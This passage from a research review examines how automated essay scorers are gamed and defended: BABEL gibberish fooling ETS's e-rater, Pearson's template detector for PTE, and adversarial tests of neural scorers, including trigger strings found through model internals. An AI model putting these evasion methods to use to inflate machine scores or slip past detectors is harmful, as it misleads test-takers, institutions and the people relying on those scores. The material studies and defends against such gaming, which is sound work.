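to the weighted sum. A student would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations above average on development, one of the two heaviest features, to gain as much. The eight is invented, because D measures how well two groups separate and not how far apart they are. But unless a program caps its features, an absurdly high value earns more than an excellent one.

BABEL's word combinations are so odd that they probably lowered its essays' scores for grammaticality, a feature ETS had added by 2016. Because the formula is a weighted sum, points for other features, including varied sentences and paragraphs with transition words, could make up for this.

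Bejar and Flor's result fits this explanation. Changing one word in twenty moves an essay slightly along the vocabulary scale, whereas BABEL essays fell beyond the end of it.

### A detector made from the same features

A program should be able to spot BABEL essays if they have feature values that student essays never have. To build one, Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest using only the feature values that e-rater had already computed. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each classify an essay by a series of cut-offs and then vote on the answer. After training on 165,070 essays, the forest correctly classified all of another 41,260, of which 21,851 came from BABEL and 19,409 from students.

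The essays were easy to tell apart. Vocabulary rarity alone had a D of 1.00 on every task, so a single cut-off on that feature would have separated nearly all the essays within a task. The training and test essays also came from the same generator and the same 100 questions. The test therefore shows that the classifier recognises other BABEL essays, but not how well it would do on essays from a different generator or from a student who had adopted some features of BABEL's style.

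ETS also needed to know how often the detector would flag real candidates' essays, so the researchers ran it on 434,656 of them from the same five tasks. These covered 581 questions, only 87 of which had been among the original 100. The detector flagged very few essays, but the paper gives inconsistent counts. According to the abstract, it flagged 76, all of which human readers had marked as unscorable or given a 1. The table of results lists 90, of which 76 came from a single task, in which candidates for the English test compare two sources. Readers had marked 58 of the 90 as unscorable, given 31 a score of 1 and given one a 2.

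The count of BABEL essays also varies. It is 106,239 in the text, but the table beside it adds up to 109,211, and the training and test sets together contain 109,273. Neither discrepancy matters much to the conclusion. Ninety flags in 434,656 essays is about one in 4,800, and readers had already judged nearly all of the flagged essays very poor.

This trial measured false alarms. Presumably none of the candidates had used BABEL, so the detector had no BABEL essays to catch, and the researchers didn't check whether it had missed essays gamed in milder ways.

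The flagged essay that Cahill and colleagues print as an example is full of misspellings. It refers to a "perusing" section and passage where one would expect "reading", and says that a method does not "fill in as takes after", which looks like a mangled "work as follows". They remark on the spelling and on the long, rare words, some of them misused, but don't suggest a cause. The essay reads as though a person or software had replaced ordinary words with synonyms, roughly the strategy that Bejar and Flor had simulated.

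As with other advisories, a flagged essay in a high-stakes exam goes to another human reader. For practice websites with no human readers, the researchers suggest reporting a score of 0. They wrote in 2018 that ETS was adding the detector to e-rater, and the company later patented the method (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*).

### Checking whether the words belong together

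Cahill and colleagues knew that a detector for one generator had limited use, so they also tried to measure something closer to what is wrong with the essays. They started from the observation that a normal text contains words with related meanings. An essay about snow is likely to mention cold, winter or ice, and unlikely to mention gluttony.

To measure this, they used word2vec, a set of word vectors that Google researchers had derived from 100 billion words of news. Each word has a list of 300 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. The relatedness of two words with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

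relatedness = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The researchers computed this for every pair of words in an essay, leaving out numbers and 54 very common words such as "the". They used the average as the essay's cohesion. The last column below gives D, which again measures how well the two groups separate.

| Task | BABEL essays | Real essays | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue essay, graduate admission | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.90 |
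| Argument essay, graduate admission | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.94 |
| Essay for prospective teachers | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.98 |
| Opinion essay, English test | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.98 |
| Comparison of two sources, English test | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.60 |

On four tasks this one number separates most BABEL essays from real ones, without any training on BABEL. It works much less well on the comparison task, where the real essays were nearly as incohesive as the gibberish, for reasons Cahill and colleagues don't explain.

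A D of 0.60 means that, at any cut-off, the share of BABEL essays caught exceeds the share of real essays wrongly flagged by at most 60 percentage points. A cut-off that catches 90% of the BABEL essays must therefore flag at least 30% of the real ones. For the 139,122 real essays on that task in the larger trial, this would mean more than 40,000 extra readings, compared with 76 for the trained detector. The researchers call the measure promising and suggest adding it to the classifier as another feature.

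The cohesion measure is still the more interesting of the two defences because it detects a fault that readers would object to. A student could avoid the BABEL detector by using slightly more common words, but would have to choose related words to avoid a low cohesion score. Related words wouldn't make the essay good, though, since a list of words about snow would presumably score very well.

### Outlier detection without examples of cheating

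The BABEL detector needed about 87,000 BABEL essays for training. No such collection exists for most kinds of gaming, which is a reason to use outlier detection instead. This method describes normal essays and flags any that differ greatly from them. By 2013, Pearson was using a version of it in the Intelligent Essay Assessor, combining rules and statistics that Pearson could make stricter for exams and looser for classroom use.

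Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, show how it works in a newer scorer built on BERT, a language model from Google. They argue that nobody can collect examples of every possible off-topic answer, so they train the scorer only on genuine, on-topic essays. As BERT processes an essay, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. For each layer, the researchers compute the average list μ over the genuine essays and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together. They then measure how far a new essay lies from the average:

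distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This quantity is the Mahalanobis distance. If the total over all layers exceeds a set threshold, the essay gets a score of 0.

With only one feature, the formula reduces to (x − m)² / s², the square of the z used in e-rater's weighted sum. An essay eight standard deviations above average in vocabulary rarity gains 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 in the weighted sum. The same value adds 8² = 64 to the distance, which counts against the essay. Because z is squared, a value far below average raises the distance as much as one equally far above it.

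Das and colleagues tested the method mainly on essays written for a different question. It outperformed the earlier methods they compared it with, but some of its accuracy came from how they trained the scorer. On nine questions from a commercial English test, a version without their added scoring component caught 43% to 86% of the off-topic essays, depending on the question. At least 97% of the essays it flagged were off-topic.

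Outlier detection misses bad-faith text that is typical, such as a memorised paragraph of filler that resembles thousands of other exam essays. It can also flag a gifted writer with an unusual style. ETS sends flagged essays to a person, so that mistake does fairly little harm, but it would be a serious injustice under a rule that automatically gives a 0.

### Whether catching BABEL fixes e-rater

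Perelman calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem", because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room. He built BABEL to show that e-rater doesn't measure meaning, and he thinks catching its essays only solves a public-relations problem for ETS. Students can still memorise long words and inflate their sentences, and test-preparation companies can teach them to. The detector would almost certainly miss such essays. NEPC's commentary supports his view and adds that expert human readers could catch the nonsense too.

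ETS's researchers see the episode as an example of how scorers normally improve. Someone finds a weakness and the developers fix it, as they did after 2001 by adding flags for repeated paragraphs. Cahill and colleagues admit that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and partly rely on writing specialists to find what they missed. They also agree with more of Perelman's criticism than he acknowledges, saying that developing features for neglected aspects of writing, such as cohesion, is perhaps more important than catching each new trick.

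Andreas Oranje, an ETS vice president, made a similar point when asked about students who had got perfect marks from another company's grader by typing lists of keywords. He told Scott (2020), in *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets*, that a system so easily gamed "needs to be revisited", although it matters whether the score affects anyone's future or just helps a student practise.

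The best evidence on this dispute is the scores the 2016 version of e-rater gave the BABEL essays before any flagging. That version had new features for coherence, grammaticality and the use of source material. If fixing weaknesses gradually improves the scorer itself, these features should have lowered the scores.

Scores fell slightly on some tasks. Cahill and colleagues report that many more essays got a 3 on both graduate-admission tasks and on the English opinion task. Scores barely changed on the teachers' test and didn't change at all on the task comparing two sources. From the same charts, Perelman estimates that about 75% of the teachers' essays and almost all of the comparison essays got 5s. He describes the English opinion essays as dropping from 5s to 4s, whereas Cahill and colleagues emphasize the 3s. On either reading, gibberish was still getting middling to high scores two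 years after BABEL appeared. Those scores were highest on the comparison task, where the cohesion measure also worked worst.

Perelman is right that the detector left the underlying weakness in place. It screens out essays e-rater shouldn't score, but any it misses get the same inflated scores as before. BABEL alone doesn't justify his further claim that ETS should immediately stop using e-rater to score TOEFL and the teachers' test, because it doesn't show how much a real student could gain under exam conditions. Bejar and Flor ran the only direct test of rare words in otherwise normal essays, and they found little benefit. Perelman reasonably objects that they changed only 5% of the words, but that doesn't show that changing 20% would work. Cahill and colleagues doubt that essays with only a fraction of BABEL's nonsense would fool e-rater as successfully, though neither side tested anything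 between 5% of words changed and total nonsense.

The effect of a modest gain in the machine's score depends on how the exam uses that score. Under the GRE rule that ETS described in 2014, only the human score counted when the two scores roughly agreed. Perelman quotes ETS's website in March 2020 as saying that the final score in such cases was the average of the two. A BABEL essay would fail under both rules because the two scores would be far apart. But if memorised vocabulary raised a student's machine score by half a point, the two scores might still agree closely enough to avoid a second reading, and under the averaging rule the student would keep half of the gain.

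ETS still defends both e-rater and the practice of screening essays before scoring them. In June 2026, its research director, Hao (2026), reported in *AI-assisted Writing* that e-rater gives AI-written essays higher scores than human readers do. He said this doesn't mean e-rater is flawed, and that ETS must expand its screening to catch such essays and be ready to update it regularly as new models appear.

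## Memorised templates and phrase matching in the Pearson Test of English

Candidates can't run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise a passage beforehand. The most useful kind is a template, which has gaps for words from the question. Pearson has described in some detail how it detects templates in the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE), whose scores people use to apply for university places and visas. Its detector compares each answer with a list of known wording, so it is the closest precedent in essay scoring for a filter that bans stock phrases from an agent's explanations. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked for Pearson, which has an interest in showing that its test is secure.

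### What a template looks like

The PTE essay task asks for an argument of 200 to 300 words. Pearson has a large pool of questions, so memorising an essay for each one is impractical. According to *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025), candidates turned to templates because one template fits many questions. An online search for "PTE templates" brings up forums, influencers and test-preparation companies that promise high scores.

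The example they print begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap. It has about 225 fixed words and only four gaps, so it reaches the recommended length before the candidate adds anything. The fixed part is full of long words and linking phrases, which essay scorers have tended to reward. But it isn't good writing, because the writer disagrees with whatever belief goes in the first gap, then explains "why many are in favour of the topic", and makes a few grammatical errors.

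*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a Pearson white paper (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), gives the opening of another template. It starts "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology", leaves a gap for the topic and continues "have become an integral part of the rising debate". With "mobile phones" in the gap, this looks like the start of an essay about mobile phones, but "school uniforms" would fit just as well.

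Candidates for other exams use the same method. TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes*, by a teacher who prepares students for TOEFL, describes a smaller-scale version in which the student memorises pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence claims that something "can improve our overall physical condition", which suits most questions, and the second makes a general point about the importance of health. Five or six such pairs, on subjects like careers and creativity, cover most of the questions. The teacher estimates that a student who uses one pair in each of the two body paragraphs will have 15% to 20% of the essay in perfect English, with too little generic text for the program to flag it as off-topic.

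PTE candidates also memorise templates for speaking tasks. In one task, they have 40 seconds to describe a picture, and some use a template in which they say "I can see" three times with a colour and three times with a number. Some choose the colours and numbers in advance, whether or not they appear in the picture. Hughes and Clesham say that these answers don't score especially well, so people evidently memorise templates even when they gain little.

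The white paper avoids the word "cheating" because many candidates are following bad advice in good faith. Coaches have told some of them that the scoring program gives higher scores to a British accent or robotic speech. Hughes and Clesham quote a Pearson-funded 2020 study by Knoch and colleagues, which found that Australia's strict residency requirements encouraged learners to adopt any strategy they thought effective, "regardless of the benefits for language learning".

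### An earlier sign in GRE scores

ETS researchers had suspected memorised text years before, when they tried to explain why e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China higher than human readers did. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) found the gap in a separate sample from the one described earlier. Issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human readers.

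The gap was smaller on the argument task. Bridgeman and colleagues took this as a further sign that memorised text was responsible, because general text is harder to fit into an essay about a specific argument. But Ramineni and Williamson's raters later noticed shell text particularly on the argument task, which is hard to reconcile with that reasoning.

Perelman suggests another contributing cause. E-rater misses many errors in the use of "a" and "the", so it may overscore native speakers of Mandarin, which has no articles. That would presumably raise scores in Taiwan too, where ETS found almost no gap. Memorised text therefore seems the better explanation, although none of these researchers measured how many points it added.

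Wendler and Bridgeman describe two steps that ETS took against memorised answers. One was to attach different instructions to the same GRE question. One candidate might have to examine an argument's unstated assumptions, while another given the same argument has to say what questions should be answered before acting on its recommendation. ETS tried such variants on 17,356 essays and found that e-rater's scores agreed with human readers' scores about as well as on the old questions. The trial didn't test whether candidates relied less on memorised text.

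The other step was software that looks for passages very similar to those in another candidate's essay. It can find a memorised passage that nobody at ETS has seen, as long as at least two candidates use it.

### Why the first content check missed templates

PTE has had a check on content since its launch in 2009. Under rules Pearson calls the content gatekeeper, an answer scored 0 if it was an inadequate length, completely off-topic, unintelligible or not in English. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, an essay now scores 0 for the whole task if it has fewer than 120 words or more than 380, and it needs 200 to 300 words for full marks on form. A 225-word template easily exceeds the 120-word minimum.

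The topic rule is harder to satisfy, but the words used to fill a template's gaps help. According to the score guide, Pearson's essay scorer uses latent semantic analysis, which estimates how similar passages are in meaning from patterns of word use in large collections of text. An essay with the question's main terms in its gaps has at least some of the expected vocabulary, which may well be enough to pass a rule aimed at completely irrelevant answers. Hughes and Clesham say that the gatekeeper caught basic templates, but that more sophisticated ones could appear "convincingly relevant" when it checked one answer at a time.

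Human experts had the same difficulty because, although they knew English well, they didn't know what other candidates had written. Samant and colleagues report that raters often give a candidate the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template. They realise that they should have flagged the earlier essays only after reading nearly identical language several times, and by then they have moved on because they score essays in a continuous stream.

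Perelman mentions an older case in which readers did notice the coaching. In 1983, Kenneth Bruffee described placement essays at Brooklyn College in which "a whole batch" used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Readers could tell from the repetition across the batch, though any one of the essays might have seemed merely stiff.

### Building a list from many answers

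Pearson introduced an automatic template detector in 2022, after more than five years of research. A program compiled the detector's list of essay templates by comparing many real answers and extracting long passages that kept recurring. It also extracted shorter pieces, called sub-templates, because candidates often combine parts of several templates. Researchers then reviewed the list to keep out ordinary phrases that any essay might contain. Hughes and Clesham say they can trace every template on the list to a website or forum that encourages people to memorise it.

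Comparing answers works because independent writers rarely produce the same long phrase. Two candidates may both write "in conclusion", but hardly anyone would independently write "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that". If hundreds of candidates write it, they almost certainly learned it from the same source.

Comparing answers to different questions is even more informative, because a paragraph that appears unchanged in essays about tourism and exams can't be much of a response to either question. For the speaking tasks, Pearson checked whether particular templates appeared with particular questions, which would have suggested that the questions had leaked. The same templates appeared across a range of questions, so people were memorising text they could use for almost any question.

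### Matching phrases and counting what is left

Samant and colleagues move a window of several consecutive words along the essay and look for approximate matches in both the sub-templates and the question, since exact matching would be easy to evade by changing a few words. They measure closeness by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Changing "upsurge" to "surge" takes two deletions, so a long passage with only that change would still be very close to the original.

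The program then counts the words that remain outside the matches. Suppose a candidate uses the 225-word template and puts 20 words in its gaps, 12 of them copied from the question. Assuming that the program matches everything correctly, it would get these counts:

| What the program counts | Words | Share of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Words that match no template | 20 | 8% |
| Words that don't match the question | 233 | 95% |
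| Words that match neither | 8 | 3% |

Samant and colleagues call the words in the last row "authentic". A candidate can't increase the number of these words by copying the question, although copying would increase the number in the first row. But the program counts any words that match nothing it has on file as authentic, which would include a memorised sentence from a new template, or gibberish.

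A random forest uses these three counts and percentages to estimate how likely it is that a human rater would call the essay heavily templated. ETS used the same kind of classifier against BABEL. Samant and colleagues chose counts and percentages as inputs because a classifier trained on the wording itself tends to learn the particular templates in its training data. With counts, Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining the classifier.

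Hughes and Clesham write that the live system gives an essay a "gaming score" from 0 to 1, which also reflects the essay's coherence and how densely the template text is packed. If the gaming score is above a set threshold, the essay automatically gets a 0. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the essay contributes about 31% of the Writing score and 7% of the overall score. A wrongful 0 could therefore do a candidate real harm, so Pearson set the threshold high.

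The detector is much less strict than a simple phrase filter, which rejects any text containing a banned phrase. Under Pearson's rules for human raters, an essay deserves a 0 for gaming only if a significant part of it is memorised and the rest neither adequately addresses the question nor shows a good-faith attempt. A candidate who opens with a memorised sentence and then argues the point properly shouldn't get a 0 for gaming. Hughes and Clesham note that leaving out all common linking phrases would make an essay worse.

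### Testing the detector

For the white paper, Pearson tested the essay detector on 2,000 randomly selected answers. Two human raters judged each answer independently, without seeing the gaming score, and agreed on 1,530. Of those, the detector flagged 16 that both raters had passed. Pearson reviewed the 16, found a significant amount of known template text in every one, and concluded that the detector had been right.

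This is plausible, since a rater can't recognise a template they have never seen. But the review was a weak test, because the detector flags essays that resemble the template list, so the flagged essays were almost certain to contain template text. Checking whether the rest of each essay addressed the question would have been more informative, but Hughes and Clesham don't report that for the 16.

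The results also exclude the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, which probably included the hardest cases, and don't show how many templated essays the detector missed. The false-positive rate of 1.04% is the 16 false positives divided by all 1,530 essays on which the raters agreed, including those both had flagged, so the rate among essays both had passed must have been higher. A similar test on 1,000 spoken answers found no false positives among the 823 on which raters agreed.

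Samant and colleagues do report misses, though from a much smaller test. Experts labelled 319 essays as having little or no templating, some, or a significant amount. The researchers trained the classifier on 213 of them and tested it on the other 106, of which 55 had a significant amount. It flagged 32 essays, all from those 55:

precision = correct flags / all flags = 32 / 32 = 100%

recall = correct flags / all heavily templated essays = 32 / 55 = 58.2%

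The perfect precision is encouraging, but only 51 essays in the test could have produced a false alarm. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such essays would still flag none of the 51 about 7% of the time. On the training essays, the raters' labels contradicted four of the 82 flags, though all four essays contained some template language.

The detector missed 42% of the heavily templated essays (23 essays). Samant and colleagues found that some of these had less template text than the essays it flagged, and others used templates that weren't on the list. A lower threshold might have caught some of the first group, but it would have caught few of the second because the program treats unknown templates as original writing.

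The labels are uncertain. Pearson had deleted the original dataset under its retention policy, so the researchers couldn't report how often raters agreed on the three categories. In a separate exercise with 4,000 essays and a yes-or-no label, two readings agreed 77% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.45.

### Detection rates after each release

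The most important finding in the 2025 paper is that candidates switched to new templates after the detector went into use. The proportion of answers the detector flagged fell steadily, but Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates, so they looked at recent answers and at social media. Influencers and forum users were saying that the "algorithm had changed" and that "PTE banned templates".

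Pearson added the new templates to its list and developed better ways of finding others. A chart covering several months shows the detection rate jumping with each new model and then declining until the next. Pearson removed the percentages and dates from the chart before publication, so readers can't tell how much the rate fell between models.

Pearson had earlier put a more hopeful interpretation on falling numbers. Rowlands, in *Navigating the latest research, innovations and product developments in language testing*, a set of slides that predates the white paper, reported that the detector was flagging fewer tests for review and took this as a sign that candidates were changing their behaviour. The slides and the 2025 paper may not count the same thing. But a fall in flags is ambiguous in any case, as a rough formula shows if we ignore false alarms:

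share flagged = share templated × share of templated answers caught

If 20% of candidates use templates and the detector catches 60% of them, it flags 12% of answers. That figure falls to 6% if half of those candidates start writing their own essays, or if they all keep using templates but the detector catches only 30% of them.

If most candidates had stopped using templates, Pearson would have found few extra cases by adding new templates to its list. The jumps suggest that many answers contained templates that the old list had missed. But Pearson also changed the models, so part of each jump may have come from those changes.

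Samant and colleagues compare the pattern to spam filtering and fraud detection, where people also adapt to each new defence. A candidate learns little about the detector from one result, but coaches can presumably learn much more by comparing the results of many students, some of whom take the test repeatedly, and then share new templates with everyone. In response, Pearson keeps searching websites and social media for new templates, looks for repeated text in large samples of recent answers and regularly updates the list.

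TOEFL Resources' *More on templates and human raters* points out that some students pay high fees for personal templates that their tutors never publish or give to anyone else. A web search won't find such a template, and neither will comparing candidates' responses if only one person uses it. Nobody has published figures on how common such templates are. If they work, a list of known templates mainly stops people who use free or cheap ones.

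### Whether coaching improved

Some reactions to the detector may have helped candidates. Samant and colleagues say that online videos increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score. The videos tell viewers to write about the question, fill each gap with more than one word and avoid mistakes in the text they add. The researchers summarise the advice as "test takers should address the question and write correct English", which are the skills the test is supposed to measure.

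This is the best evidence that a phrase detector can push people towards the construct, but it is limited. The paper doesn't report how many videos the researchers watched or whether candidates' writing improved. The advice about filling gaps is also ambiguous. Longer insertions may express a real argument, but they also raise the count of authentic words, which would help a candidate get past the detector whatever the content.

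Coaching websites give different advice about templates. E2Language's *PTE Academic* tells candidates that the essay mark now depends much more on what they argue, and warns that generic template language may look unoriginal to a human rater. EduBenchmark's *PTE Essay Writing Scoring & Structure* still recommends a "PTE 90 score essay template" (90 is the highest possible score). Neither page is dated, so they can't show a trend. E2Language links its advice to human review and a new marking scale, which suggests the detector wasn't the only reason coaches changed their message.

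### Giving human raters the detector's evidence

Hughes and Clesham explain that Pearson could responsibly give automatic zeros only to answers that human raters would consistently agree on. In less obvious cases, a person has to decide whether the candidate's own contribution is good enough, but someone who reads one answer at a time may not know which parts are memorised.

In 2024, Pearson combined the two for a pair of speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. A human rater and the program both score the content of each answer. The rater also sees a label, based on the gaming score, showing whether the detector found strong signs of gaming, some signs or almost none. Raters had said they preferred clear labels to a detailed report. If the human's content score disagrees with the program's, a senior rater makes the final decision.

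The label gives a rater information about thousands of other answers that they could not get from reading this one, however carefully. But a rater who has just read "Significant evidence of gaming" may judge the rest of the answer more harshly than it deserves.

Pearson's trial of the new arrangement couldn't show whether this happens, because raters didn't see the labels during it. Among the 998 people who took the trial's field test, speaking scores with and without human rating correlated at .95. That is reassuring for ordinary candidates, but a correlation across the whole group is weak evidence about the few whose answers were heavily memorised. There may also have been fewer such candidates than in a real exam, where people have more to gain.

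Pearson (2025) announced in July that from 7 August it would use AI alongside human experts "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses". According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, a person and the program now both score content on seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, and a second person settles any disagreement. Pearson also says there that the rater sees only the candidate's response, but the passage is about anonymity, so it is unclear whether essay raters get the detector's label.

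The current marking scale may help with templates that raters don't recognise. In the score guide, essay content gets a mark from 0 to 6. An essay that relies on significant amounts of memorised material and doesn't deal properly with the question still gets a 0 for content, and therefore nothing for the whole task. But an essay that makes "largely generic statements" can get no more than about a 2 for content, wherever the statements came from. A rater can therefore mark down a private or brand-new template for saying little about the question. Pearson hasn't reported how reliably raters do this.

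Hughes and Clesham also want questions that are harder to answer with memorised text. They note that every high-stakes English test has some kind of essay task and that templates for all of them are available online. They don't expect new questions to solve the problem permanently, because motivated candidates will eventually learn to game those too.

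## Neural and language-model scorers under the same tests

The scorers described so far mostly count features their developers chose. Newer ones learn which patterns go with high grades, and the latest use large language models that can follow an argument. If padding and gibberish succeeded only because the older scorers ignored meaning, the newer ones should resist them.

### Altering an answer and scoring it again

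A simple test is to take real answers, change them in ways that add nothing of value, and see whether the scores rise. Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source scorers this way and argued that testing organisations should measure the risk of gaming before using a scorer. *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines to gaming* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent filed in 2014, describes the procedure in more detail. Heilman is one of its inventors.

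The scorer first grades a set of ordinary answers. A program then makes the same change to all of them, and the scorer grades them again. The average rise is the "score lift":

lift = (1/N) × Σ [score(altered answer) − score(original answer)]

Here N is the number of answers. The test needs no human graders, because pasting an answer in twice doesn't improve it. A clear rise in score counts against the scorer, even if it agrees well with human graders on ordinary answers.

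The patent reports a trial on three scorers and ten questions. The researchers repeated each answer up to two extra times, added 0, 15 or 30 words from the question, and added up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. They tried these changes alone and together, for 54 combinations including the unaltered answer, and recorded the most successful one for each question.

One scorer, labelled JZ, did much worse than the others. On four of the ten questions, the best combination of tricks raised its average score by more than a point. Adding two extra copies of the answer raised its scores by only 0.18 points on average, so the larger gains probably came mainly from the added words or from combining tricks. All three scorers gave some credit for random words copied from the question.

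The patent doesn't say where the scorers came from, but its design matches Higgins and Heilman's 2014 trial, in which all the programs came from a single short-answer competition. If they are the same programs, their developers were all trying to match the same human grades, yet one program was far easier to game than the other two. A low lift proves less than a high one, because it only covers the tricks the researchers thought of.

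### Scorers that learn their own features

A neural scorer learns from the text of essays by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the human grades. Its designers don't have to specify features such as paragraph count or rare words. By 2019, neural scorers agreed with human graders better than the feature-based programs did. But their training has the same goal Page set in the 1960s, to reproduce the grades on a sample of mostly good-faith essays. If a crude pattern predicts those grades well, training puts little pressure on the scorer to learn anything deeper.

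Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested four neural scorers and EASE, the feature-based program that BABEL had fooled. They altered 2,600 student answers from the eight Hewlett sets, usually changing up to a quarter of each. They added song lyrics, Wikipedia sentences or false statements to some versions, and removed or shuffled sentences in others.

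EASE gave 82% of the altered answers a higher score than the originals. The neural scorers differed widely in how they responded to added text. A memory network, which compares each essay with stored examples of every grade, raised about half the scores, by an average of about 30% of the score range. SkipFlow, which was designed to follow the flow of an essay, moved most scores only slightly. LSTM-MoT, which reads an essay as a sequence and averages the results, raised fewer than 9% of the scores and lowered most of the others substantially.

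Kabra's team also tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the added material by keeping answers at their original length in one condition and letting them grow in the other. Letting them grow raised the share of answers whose scores improved, by an average of 12% when the new text came at the start and 7% when it came at the end. The extra length made no difference when the new text came in the middle. Irrelevant additions did about as well as relevant ones, which suggests that the scorers weren't checking whether the new sentences related to the question.

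The team then submitted BABEL essays. The table shows the reported scores converted to percentages of each question's range, so 0% is the lowest possible mark and 100% is the highest.

| Scorer | Average for BABEL essays | Range across the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 34% | 20–40% |
| LSTM-MoT | 45% | 30–57% |
| EASE | 65% | 30–80% |
| Memory network | 81% | 60–100% |
| BERT-based scorer | 92% | 87–97% |

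Two of the neural scorers rewarded gibberish more than the old feature-based program did. Nobody could have predicted this from their agreement with human graders, because SkipFlow and the memory network have almost the same agreement on ordinary essays, 0.76 and 0.78 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

The BERT-based scorer is the most surprising of the five, because its developers built it to resist bad-faith essays. In *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019) gave it separate scores for coherence and for relevance to the question. They trained the coherence score on shuffled essays and the relevance score on essays written for other questions, with a target score of 0 for these essays in both cases. A second program combined these scores with countable features, including length. Liu and colleagues report that the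 combined scorer beat others by a wide margin when the data included such essays.

A BABEL essay belongs to neither group, because it uses keywords from the question and isn't a shuffled version of a better-ordered essay. Assuming that Kabra's team ran the scorer with both checks in place, it had been trained to recognise two particular kinds of bad essay and was tested on a third. ETS's BABEL detector and Pearson's template list are also limited to recognising particular kinds of bad essay.

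Kabra's team also asked 200 people to score some of the altered answers. About 69% scored shuffled answers lower than the originals, 72% did so for answers with repeated sentences, and 80% for answers with added false statements. These figures show that most people notice such changes, but the figures probably exaggerate the gap between people and machines, because the researchers chose alterations that the machines had failed to penalise properly, and some of the participants saw the original answer and its score before grading the altered one.

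### Overstable and oversensitive

Kabra and colleagues call a scorer "overstable" when it fails to respond to changes a person would notice. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause of overstability and found that scorers can also be oversensitive, changing the score a great deal when the essay has hardly changed.

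The researchers applied integrated gradients, a technique that divides a score among the words of the essay, to SkipFlow, the memory network and a BERT scorer of their own. The technique starts from a blank input, gradually turns it into the real essay, and adds up how much each word moves the score.

On one question about censorship in libraries, the memory network gave some of its largest credits to "to", "of" and "are". SkipFlow gave no credit to anything after roughly the first third of an essay. In a related paper, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) kept only the most influential words in each essay. SkipFlow needed about 31% of an essay's words to come within a point of the essay's original score, and the memory network needed about 51%. The shortened essays were usually unreadable.

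Word order mattered little as well. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 3% for BERT and 2% for the memory network, and about half of the scores that changed went up. Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers behave like "bag-of-words models", which ignore the order of words in a text. Page's group had designed his program to largely ignore word order, whereas these networks had access to it but learned to make little use of it.

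The false statement in Parekh's title affected scores less than the title suggests. In the example that Singla and colleagues print, adding the claim that the world is flat to the start of an essay raised its score from 24 to 25 out of 30 with SkipFlow and from 21 to 22 with BERT, and left it at 18 with the memory network. The scorers failed to penalise the falsehood, but a writer would gain little by adding one.

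In contrast to the BABEL results for e-rater, the neural scorers in this study tended to subtract credit for rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and to add it for common ones such as "celebration". A student who had memorised impressive vocabulary to raise their e-rater score might have lost marks with these scorers.

To show oversensitivity, Singla's team searched for short strings of words that would change the score of almost any essay. They started with the word "the" repeated several times, then used the scorer's internal calculations to find replacements that moved the score in the direction they wanted. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" made SkipFlow raise the score of every essay on one question, by an average of half the score range. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered the scores of 97% of the essays on another question.

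Those are among the best examples. In the fuller results, three-word strings intended to raise scores did so on 41% to 100% of essays, depending on the scorer and question. Strings of 20 words worked on 61% to 100%. Many of the strings also worked on other questions, so a coaching company could have sold them as all-purpose templates. But finding them this way requires access to the scorer's internals, which exam candidates don't have.

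The explanation is much the same as for length. Some of the words were rare in the training essays and happened to appear mostly in essays with a particular grade. On one question, "homesickness" was associated with the top mark. The word may well have indicated a good answer when students chose it because they had understood the passage, but the scorer still rewarded it when it appeared outside any sentence.

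### Retraining and screening

Kabra's team tried to fix this by training the scorers on altered answers. They mixed equal numbers of original and altered answers and lowered each altered answer's target score by the average amount people had taken off. This helped only slightly, even against the kind of alteration used in training.

Singla's team built two detectors to screen essays beforehand and did not change the scorers. The first is based on how the scorer distributed credit among the words, since the added strings received about three times as much credit as words in a normal essay. It classified 94.3% of the test essays correctly on average, including essays with strings it hadn't seen in training.

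Half of the essays in that test contained an added string, which makes the detector look more practical than it is. For one question, it caught 99% of the altered essays, and 84% of the essays it flagged were altered. These figures imply it also flagged about 19% of the unaltered essays. In an exam where almost everyone is honest, nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

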